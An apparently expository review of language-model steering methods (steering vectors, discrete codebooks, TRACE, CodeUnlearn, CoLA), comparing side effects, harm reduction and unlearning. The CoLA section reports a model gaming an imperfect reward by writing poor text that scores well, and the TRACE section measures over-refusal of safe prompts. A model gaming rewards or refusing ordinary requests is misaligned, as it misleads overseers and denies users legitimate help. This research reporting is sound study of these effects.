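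Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. On average, each of these also significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, or 33% to 50% of all the pairs tested. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of coefficients, but the strongest exceeded one point on the smallest model. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

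Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. On the smallest model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed only nine. A single contrast, between elaborate and terse responses, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. For example, a vector for initiative also tends to make explanations longer and more detailed.

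Some of these changes may not count as side effects. A concise answer has to leave something out, so a drop in depth could be part of what the user asked for. But the behaviours aren't just different names for the same thing. In unsteered responses, the strongest common pattern explained no more than 10% of the variation in the ratings, and response length explained at most 19% of the measured side effects. The judge's reliability is a bigger worry. A second judge model agreed with it closely, but human raters who didn't know which responses were steered reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

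In their summarisation experiments, Braun and colleagues found that steering for one of four properties generally left the others unchanged, except that steering for toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Ong and colleagues, who included many closely related behaviours and could detect shifts as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points. Braun and colleagues looked at only four fairly distinct properties, and a summary has to follow its source, which limits how much else can change.

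### Can a user see them coming?

Ong and colleagues tested several ways of predicting steering's side effects by comparing the steering vectors for two behaviours. The best explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects. Such comparisons are a common shortcut, based on the idea that steering for one behaviour should affect the other if their vectors point in similar directions.

Part of the reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. On the smallest model, steering for thoroughness made responses disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Braun and colleagues found a milder imbalance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where steering for negative sentiment didn't make the summaries noticeably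 more toxic.

The shortcut is especially risky for safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the model's direction for refusing requests and its measured effect on refusals. A user therefore can't safely assume that a vector nearly at right angles to that direction will leave refusals unchanged.

The researchers predicted side effects better when they estimated how the later layers would transform the steering vector. Using unsteered responses, they fitted a linear map from the activations at the steered layer to those a few layers later, and a linear probe for each behaviour at the later layer. They then passed the steering vector through the map and measured how far the result pointed along each probe. The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50% to 58% for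 always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Some behaviours changed easily whatever the researchers steered for, and knowing which ones did so predicted size better than the method did.

### Why this doesn't make codes safer

The evidence shows more side effects from steering vectors than from codes, but this difference mostly reflects what researchers measured. Codes may also have side effects that the tests didn't detect. If researchers had tested steering vectors only by counting keywords, they would have missed the invented facts and the changes in thoroughness.

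Later layers probably process a forced code in much the same way as a steering vector. Forcing a code also shifts the activations in the residual stream, and that shift can overlap with whatever the later layers use to represent tone, detail or uncertainty.

Codes may have two advantages over steering vectors. Their fixed size prevents users from choosing extreme coefficients, which caused the worst damage in the steering-vector studies. The model has also learned to work with sums of codes, so the output after one-code forcing may be closer to what later layers normally receive than an activation with an arbitrary vector added. All-codes forcing loses much of this protection because it erases the information in a head's output and can make the vector unusually long, but it was also the more effective setting on the Wikipedia model.

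Side effects generally grow with control. A steering vector that made nearly every text mention football, whatever the prompt, would probably make the texts much less relevant. To compare the methods fairly, a researcher would have to adjust the vector until the topic appeared as often as it does with forced codes, and then compare the side effects.

Most of the measures used for steering vectors also wouldn't work on the codebook models that Tamkin and colleagues steered. Neither model was trained to follow instructions, and both would probably do little better than guessing on tests of knowledge or mathematics, so steering could hardly lower their scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that low starting scores already hid some damage in their 2-billion-parameter model, which is about five times as large as the Wikipedia model.

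### What to measure for codes

The most obvious omission from the experiments of Tamkin and colleagues is a test of fluency and coherence, and the published models are good enough for one. A researcher could give the same prompts to the codebook model, with and without forced codes, and to the ordinary finetuned model, with and without a steering vector. Comparing the two models' unsteered texts would show how the 39% rise in perplexity affects what a reader sees. The further effect of forcing codes would show up in a comparison of the codebook model's texts with and without them.

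The batches would have to be larger than the 40 or so texts used to calculate each topic percentage. If 60% of unsteered texts were coherent, 40 texts per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 30%. Detecting a fall to 50% with the same probability would take nearly 400 texts per condition.

The loss on ordinary Wikipedia articles would be even easier to measure. A researcher could force one to eight copies of a code while the model reads the articles, and record how much worse its predictions get. Researchers have already published curves of this kind for steering vectors.

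The steered texts need a wider check for unintended changes in content. Scoring them for other topics, sentiment and length would show whether the football codes add anything besides football, such as a more positive tone or a preference for American subjects. The scores would make a small version of the table that Ong and colleagues built.

It is harder to test whether steering makes a model invent facts. The Wikipedia model's claims are unreliable even without forcing, so a few more false ones would be difficult to attribute to the codes. The test needs a codebook model that can summarise a document accurately without steering.

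## Have discrete codes been used to control larger models?

Researchers have used discrete codes to control models with 8 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the Wikipedia model that Tamkin and colleagues steered, but mostly without forcing a code for a topic. One system uses codes to decide when to steer and in which direction, then applies an edit of adjustable size. In another, a trained policy chooses from 64 codes at every token, and nobody has clearly established what those codes mean. The method most similar to that of Tamkin and colleagues deletes codes instead of forcing them, and it was used on a model smaller than the Wikipedia one.

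### Codebooks fitted to a finished model

Researchers can fit a codebook to the activations of a trained model and keep it outside the model's computation, as they do with an SAE. This avoids the finetuning and loss of accuracy that come with a codebook model. The codes then describe the model's activity but don't affect it until someone uses them to make an edit.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, built a codebook of this kind, called CLVQ-VAE. It takes each token's activation at one layer, replaces it with the single nearest code, and learns to predict the model's activations four layers later (for example, from layer 28 to layer 32 in LLaMA-2-7B). The network that makes the prediction can also use the original activations, so the codes don't have to carry all the information.

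To test whether the codes matter, the researchers removed them from a vector that represents a whole sentence. For each sentence, they found the token with the most influence on the model's prediction and looked up its code $e$. They then took that code's direction out of the sentence vector $h$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot e}{|e|^2}\, e$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $e$ is (2, 0), the result is (0, 4). A classifier trained on the original sentence vectors was then tested on the edited ones. For the two larger models, the table shows the percentage of its accuracy that the classifier lost. The clustering method uses the centre of the nearest cluster of activations in place of a code.

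| Model | Task | Clustering | Codebook on one layer | SAE across layers | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Film reviews | 14.1 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Toxic comments | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | News topics | 4.7 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Film reviews | 22.8 | 29.6 | 0.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Toxic comments | 23.6 | 28.8 | 0.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | News topics | 15.0 | 19.3 | −0.2 | 15.1 |

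Removing codes had a much larger effect than removing SAE directions. But on LLaMA-2-7B, the largest model in the study, clustering had a larger effect than CLVQ-VAE on all three tasks, and the simpler codebook had a larger effect on two. Predicting a later layer doesn't seem to have helped on that model.

The paper's most striking result comes from RoBERTa, a much smaller model, where the classifier lost 93% of its accuracy on film reviews, falling to 5.9%. It gave the opposite answer almost every time, whereas erasing the sentiment should have left its accuracy near the 50% or so expected from guessing. Removing the direction therefore mostly reversed the sentiment that the classifier detected.

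The test measures what information a classifier can extract from a vector. Methods that are good at detection are often bad at steering, as the linear probe was on *AxBench*, so these numbers are only weak evidence about control over what a model writes.

### TRACE picks the edit with a code

In *TRACE*, the same team (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used codebooks to change generated text, to try to stop three chat models from writing harmful responses. The models were Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and InternLM3, each with about 8 billion parameters. The team kept the models frozen and trained a separate codebook of 800 codes for each model on each of two safety datasets, WildGuard and S-Eval.

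Unlike the codes of Tamkin and colleagues, these codes had some supervision. An extra term in the loss pushed harmful and safe responses towards different codes. Each code then got a harmfulness score based on the training responses in which it appeared. If a code appeared in $N$ responses, $H$ of them harmful, and the overall share of harmful responses was $r$, its adjusted share is

$$p = \frac{H + 10r}{N + 10}$$

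The score $s$ rescales this share so that 0 means average, 1 means always harmful and −1 means never harmful. Suppose 30% of all responses are harmful. A code that appears in 40 responses, 30 of them harmful, has an adjusted share of 33/50, or 0.66, and a score of (0.66 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.51. A code that appears in only two responses, both harmful, scores only 0.17 because two responses are weak evidence.

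The system uses the codes for detection and for steering. The detector is a small recurrent network that reads each token's activation and code, and estimates the chance $q_t$ that the response becomes harmful at that token. It combines these estimates into a running risk:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 - q_i)$$

Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for three tokens give a risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The risk never falls as tokens are added, and software can stop the response when the risk passes a threshold. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, this detector beat a rival called Kelp in five of six comparisons during generation. But the codes contributed little to this result. On Qwen and WildGuard, the detector scored 0.837 with activations and codes, 0.844 with activations alone and 0.795 with codes alone.

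Steering doesn't wait for the risk to rise. After each generated token, the system looks up the token's code and leaves the activation alone if the code's score is zero or below. If the code is harmful, the system finds its benign partner, which is the benign code whose tokens have the most similar average activation. Let $\Delta$ be the benign average minus the harmful one. The system rotates the activation $x$ towards $\Delta$ without changing its length:

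$$x' = |x|\left[\frac{\sin((1-\beta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat{x} + \frac{\sin(\beta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat{\Delta}\right], \qquad \beta = \lambda\,\frac{s}{s_{\max}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $\Delta$, the hats mark vectors scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ is a strength that the user chooses. Suppose $x$ is (2, 0), $\Delta$ points along (0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A code with the highest score turns the activation 45 degrees, halfway toward $\Delta$, to (1.41, 1.41). A code with 40% of the maximum score turns it 18 degrees, to (1.90, 0.62).

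The system therefore chooses the concept discretely but edits the activation continuously. The code determines whether the system edits a token and in which direction, while $\lambda$ and the harmfulness score determine how far the activation moves. The code vector itself never enters the model. The edit resembles all-codes forcing only when $\lambda$ is 1 and the code is the most harmful one. The activation then keeps its length but points exactly along $\Delta$, whatever its original direction.

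### The same trade-off as with a steering vector

TRACE has a strength setting, so its users must choose how strongly to steer, as users of steering vectors do. Garg and colleagues tested TRACE at four strengths, using 200 harmful and 200 safe prompts for each model and dataset. The next table gives their results for Qwen on WildGuard. Non-repetition is roughly the share of three-word sequences in the responses that are distinct.

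| $\lambda$ | Still harmful (%) | Non-repetition | Safe responses that newly failed a text-quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.0 | 0.82 | 3 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 41.0 | 0.54 | 10 of 200 |
| 0.75 | 30.0 | 0.51 | 11 of 200 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 0.47 | 17 of 200 |

Increasing the strength reduced harmful responses, but it also increased repetition and did more damage to safe responses. The researchers acknowledge that some of the drop in harmful responses may come from degraded text. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, average non-repetition was 0.84 at a strength of 0.25 and 0.52 at the strengths they finally chose, so degraded text could account for a sizeable part of the drop.

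Garg and colleagues also tried replacing the rotation with plain addition, $x + \lambda (s/s_{\max}) \Delta$. This is an ordinary steering vector, except that the code picks a new vector at each token. They prefer the rotation because it left fewer harmful responses, but the settings they compare also did different amounts of damage. Addition at a strength of 4 is a better match for rotation at 0.5. With these settings, 45.5% of responses on WildGuard were still harmful with addition and 41.0% with rotation, a gap that chance could easily produce with 200 prompts. Non-repetition was also similar (0.57 and 0.54), and addition spoiled fewer safe responses (4 against 10). The two were also close on S-Eval. The rotation's clearest advantage is that its strength has a natural maximum, so the user has a smaller range to search.

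Another of their experiments gave every harmful code the same weight, so that a mildly suspicious code triggered as large an edit as the worst one. At a strength of 0.5, this cut harmful responses on WildGuard from 41% to 17%, but the number of spoiled safe responses rose from 10 to 30. Keeping the graded weights and raising the strength to 1 left 21% of responses harmful and spoiled 17 safe ones. The pattern was the same on S-Eval. Grading the edit seems to have been worthwhile here, since over both datasets equal weights spoiled 79 of 400 safe responses and graded weights at a strength of 1 spoiled 54, for nearly the same reduction in harm.

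### What TRACE was compared with

Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with two steering-vector methods on the same models and prompts. The first adds a refusal direction at every token with a coefficient of 1. This direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The second, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds a refusal direction only when the prompt matches a learned condition. They also tried Self-Reminder, which places instructions to answer responsibly before and after the user's request.

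The next table shows harmful responses averaged over all six combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the range of changes in refusal rate on prompts the models had originally answered safely.

| Method | Still harmful (%) | Change in refusals on safe prompts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.4 | – |
| Self-Reminder | 43.3 | −8.9 to +10.2 |
| Refusal direction, always added | 0.0 | +12.7 to +76.6 |
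| CAST | 33.7 | +8.8 to +34.3 |
| TRACE | 29.2 | −0.2 to +1.2 |

The constant refusal vector eliminated harmful responses by making the models refuse nearly everything. With TRACE, the models still gave some harmful responses, but they refused safe prompts about as often as before. Even excluding the constant vector, TRACE didn't always reduce harm the most. For InternLM on WildGuard, 43.5% of responses were still harmful with TRACE, compared with 29.7% with CAST.

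This experiment compares a codebook system with steering vectors on models of a useful size, but it has some problems. The researchers learned TRACE's codes and tuned its strength on the training portions of the two datasets, but they built the refusal vectors from other data and didn't adjust them. They also tried the constant vector at only one strength, and a smaller coefficient might have reduced harm with fewer refusals.

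Counting refusals also favours TRACE. A refusal vector is designed to push the model towards refusing, whereas TRACE pushes it towards the nearest benign code, so TRACE's side effects are likely to take another form. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss garbled answers. At the chosen strengths, 98 of 1,200 safe validation responses (8%) passed the text-quality check before steering and failed it afterwards. In a separate run with Qwen on the WildGuard test set, TRACE edited at least one token in 1,081 of 1,441 safe responses, and about 11% of all tokens in safe responses.

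The comparison also can't show how much the codes contributed, because TRACE differs from the constant vector in when it acts, how far it moves an activation and how many directions it can use. A system that used the detector's risk to switch a single vector on and off might be just as selective without using any codes to steer.

Codes make it possible to record every edit. To make the record readable, Garg and colleagues had Google's Gemini model name each code three times from 25 excerpts, and kept the names that agreed. For Qwen and WildGuard, 422 of the 800 codes got a name. A typical edit moved activations away from a code for instructional guides on cyberattacks and towards one for refusing requests for information. But both codes had names in only 7.9% of the edits. In the rest, at least one code is recorded only by its number.

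Steering with TRACE made generation only 3% slower, a far smaller slowdown than with the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, because TRACE looks up one code in one layer instead of searching a codebook in every attention head. Fitting each TRACE codebook took 3 to 16 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

### Deleting codes to remove a topic

Tamkin and colleagues steered a model toward topics but didn't try to remove any. Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) tried this in *CODEUNLEARN*, using a model that does compute with its codes. They wanted to make a model forget a topic, such as someone's personal details, without retraining it each time.

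They used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, to translate books from English to French. They placed a single codebook of 25,000 codes in the third layer of the encoder and kept eight codes active for each token. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues, they put the codebook after the attention output joins the residual stream, so everything in the stream had to pass through the codes. Linear layers before and after the codebook worked much like an SAE's encoder and decoder.

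To find the codes for a word such as "love", the researchers took 500 sentences that contained it and made a copy of each with an unrelated word in its place. They counted how often each code was on in the two sets, using the ratio

$$R = \log_2 \frac{f_{\text{topic}} + \epsilon}{f_{\text{control}} + \epsilon}$$

where $f$ is a code's frequency and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A code that is on four times as often with "love" has an $R$ of about 2. The researchers deleted each code with a positive $R$ if a chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. From then on, the model had to use the most similar codes that remained.

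The next table shows how deletion affected the translations' BLEU scores. The model's gain is its improvement from training on the task, so a loss of 100% means it scored the same as before that training.

| Word | Codes deleted | Gain lost on sentences with the word (%) | Gain lost on other sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 207 | 113 | 38 |
| Julien | 255 | 113 | 66 |
| Captain | 137 | 72 | 10 |
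| Poor | 151 | 71 | 27 |
| Wish | 217 | 145 | 88 |
| White | 179 | 157 | 10 |
| Black | 190 | 85 | 16 |

On average, the model lost 108% of its gain on sentences with the word and 36% on other sentences. The deletion clearly affected the intended sentences far more, but Wu and colleagues' description of the damage elsewhere as minimal fits only some of the words. For "wish", the model lost most of its gain on sentences without the word. Their test may have contributed to this, because when many codes are tested at a 5% threshold, some unrelated codes will pass by chance, and deleting them removes other things the model has learned.

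The percentages also need careful interpretation because they depend on the size of the original gain. On another measure of quality, the loss for "white" was 403%, probably because the gain was small rather than because the translations were very bad.

One example of this forgetting is a sentence in which Julien resumes his story. After the researchers deleted 16 codes, the French had "je" (I) in place of his name, and after they deleted 133, it had "M. Rochester", a character from *Jane Eyre*. The model replaced the name with something the remaining codes could express, which might be worse than omitting the name if the aim is to protect someone's privacy.

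Deleting the codes for "love" also worsened translations of sentences containing "like". Wu and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to remove the idea and not just the word, but it would be a side effect if the goal were to remove only the word.

They compared the method with the same model before deletion and before training, so the results don't show whether subtracting a steering vector for love would have worked better. The model is also smaller than the one Tamkin and colleagues steered towards football. We have to look at models of a different design for evidence about scale.

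### Sixty-four actions built into Llama

In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of 64 codes that influence every token it writes. They call the codes latent actions and the system CoLA. They mainly wanted to make it easier to use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from a score. Choosing among 64 actions at each step is a much smaller problem than choosing among about 128,000 tokens, as an ordinary Llama model has to.

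CoLA learns the actions without labels, using two networks. One takes the text so far plus the next token and picks one of the 64 actions. The other, which contains the Llama model, takes the text so far and the chosen action and predicts the next token. Together they perform well only if the action carries useful information about what comes next.

An action can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, while identifying one of 128,000 tokens takes about 17, so an action can only narrow the options for the next token. For example, if a model assigns equal probability to "lovely", "fine", "awful" and "grim" after "The weather was", an action that separates good weather from bad would raise the correct word's probability from 25% to 50% and cut the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. Real actions need not correspond to such clear categories.

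Jia and colleagues chose discrete actions because they limit how much information each action can carry. In earlier work they cite, continuous actions stored details of the immediate next step and nothing more general. When Jia and colleagues assigned actions by distance, as a VQ-VAE does, the model used only a few of the 64 actions. To prevent this, they let the network score all 64 directly and added a loss term that discouraged it from settling on a few.

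When CoLA generates text, the next token isn't available, so a third network, the policy, chooses the action from the text so far. The policy first learns to imitate the choices of the network that had access to the next token. Once the policy has chosen an action, the model outputs the most probable token given that action. Only the choice of action is random, and there are 64 actions, so the model can produce at most 64 different next tokens at any point.

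CoLA uses the action without a strength coefficient, and in that respect it is closer to a codebook model than TRACE is. But it joins the action to the output of the Llama layers and passes both through two further blocks, instead of adding the action to the residual stream. The same action can therefore have quite different effects in different contexts.

### Does CoLA give better control?

Jia and colleagues first tested whether the actions affect the text. They had the model continue the same openings several times with randomly chosen actions, and used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the continuations were. The continuations varied more than the original Llama model's, and the variety grew with more training, so the actions do influence what the model writes. But it is hard to distinguish interesting variety from text that drifts off topic using this kind of measure.

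They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy while leaving the rest of the model fixed. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, CoLA scored 42.4 and the comparison Llama model scored 38.2. With a search procedure that explored many possible solutions, CoLA scored 68.2 and Llama scored 63.0. The next table gives the success scores on two text-based simulations, one of household tasks and one of school science. "New" means kinds of task that weren't in the training data.

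| Task | Llama, finetuned | Llama, after reinforcement learning | CoLA, finetuned | CoLA, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, familiar | 68.6 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| Household, new | 67.9 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 74.6 |
| Science, familiar | 17.0 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Science, new | 17.5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.8 |

After reinforcement learning, CoLA led Llama by an average of 7.2 points, but it had already led by 5.2 points beforehand. Some of that early lead may have little to do with discrete control, since CoLA uses about 10 billion parameters to write text, compared with Llama's 8 billion, and its new parts had trained on up to 200 billion extra tokens. Reinforcement learning raised CoLA's scores by an average of 2.8 points and Llama's by 0.7, and this difference best supports the idea of choosing among fewer actions.

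The most relevant result for steering is about side effects. Jia and colleagues trained both models to write in styles such as academic and literary, using an imperfect automatic score as the reward. Researchers normally add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to write bad text that scores well. When Jia and colleagues removed the penalty, Llama's responses became much worse. When asked for the longest river in Africa, it replied that it would like to clarify what the user meant. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama's responses without the penalty to those with it only 3.5% of the time. For CoLA the figure was 52.7%, so removing the penalty did no harm.

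A likely reason is that training could change only which of the 64 actions CoLA chose. The part of the model that turns actions into words stayed the same, so every token was still the model's top choice for some action. A steering vector with a high coefficient has no such safeguard. But the safeguard comes from freezing most of the model as well as from using discrete actions, and the comparison changes both at once.

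In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two Qwen models that take images and text as input, using 128 actions. They used four reinforcement-learning algorithms to train the models for role-playing and personalised conversation. A judge model scored each response against a reference response, with a score of 1 meaning that the two were equally good.

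| Model | Choosing tokens | Choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 0.859 | 0.882 |

The scores are averages over the four algorithms. Actions did better with all four, but the advantage was less than half as large on the bigger model. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, though they give little reason to expect a larger benefit in larger models. The responses were again more varied. With one algorithm, the average similarity between responses to the same role-playing prompt fell from 0.93 to 0.80. Generating text took about 13% longer because the model has to choose an action before each token.

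Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what CoLA's actions mean. A user therefore can't choose an action for its meaning and force the model to use it, but has to supply a reward and retrain the policy for each new goal. Even if their meanings were known, the actions might not suit direct use. CoLA learns them by looking one token ahead, so they probably relate more to the next word than to the topic of a whole text.

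### Are these tests of forced codes at scale?

The systems use "codebook" to mean different things, and this difference matters more than their size. The third column of the next table shows what the code does in the running model.

| System | Largest model | Role of the code | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeUnlearn | T5-small, about 60 million parameters | The model computes with it, and researchers delete it | The same model before deletion |
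| CLVQ-VAE | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | It labels a token and supplies a direction to remove | Clusters and SAE directions |
| TRACE | Three models, 8 billion each | It labels a token and selects a continuous edit | Refusal vectors and a prompt |
| CoLA | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | The model computes with it, and a policy selects it | Reinforcement learning on tokens |

None of these methods forces a code with a known meaning in a large model. CoLA comes closest in how it works, because it feeds the model a whole code at every token. With CoLA, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to write with codes and still performed well, which Tamkin and colleagues couldn't have known from a model with 410 million. CoLA doesn't show that a user could find a code for a given topic, such as football, in a model that large.

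TRACE uses named codes and compares its method with steering-vector baselines, but its own edit is effectively a steering vector. Its good results are evidence for choosing the vector token by token and adjusting its size, and its test with equal weights is weak evidence against all-or-nothing edits.

TRACE could still provide a fairly direct test of forcing. A researcher could replace a harmful activation with the average activation of the benign code, instead of rotating it part of the way. This would be a discrete swap like the one from state 40 to state 59, but in an 8-billion-parameter model, and the existing results for rotation and addition would serve as baselines. The models were never trained with such replacements, so the quality of the text might well drop. The size of that drop would show how much a larger model needs the finetuning that codebook models get.
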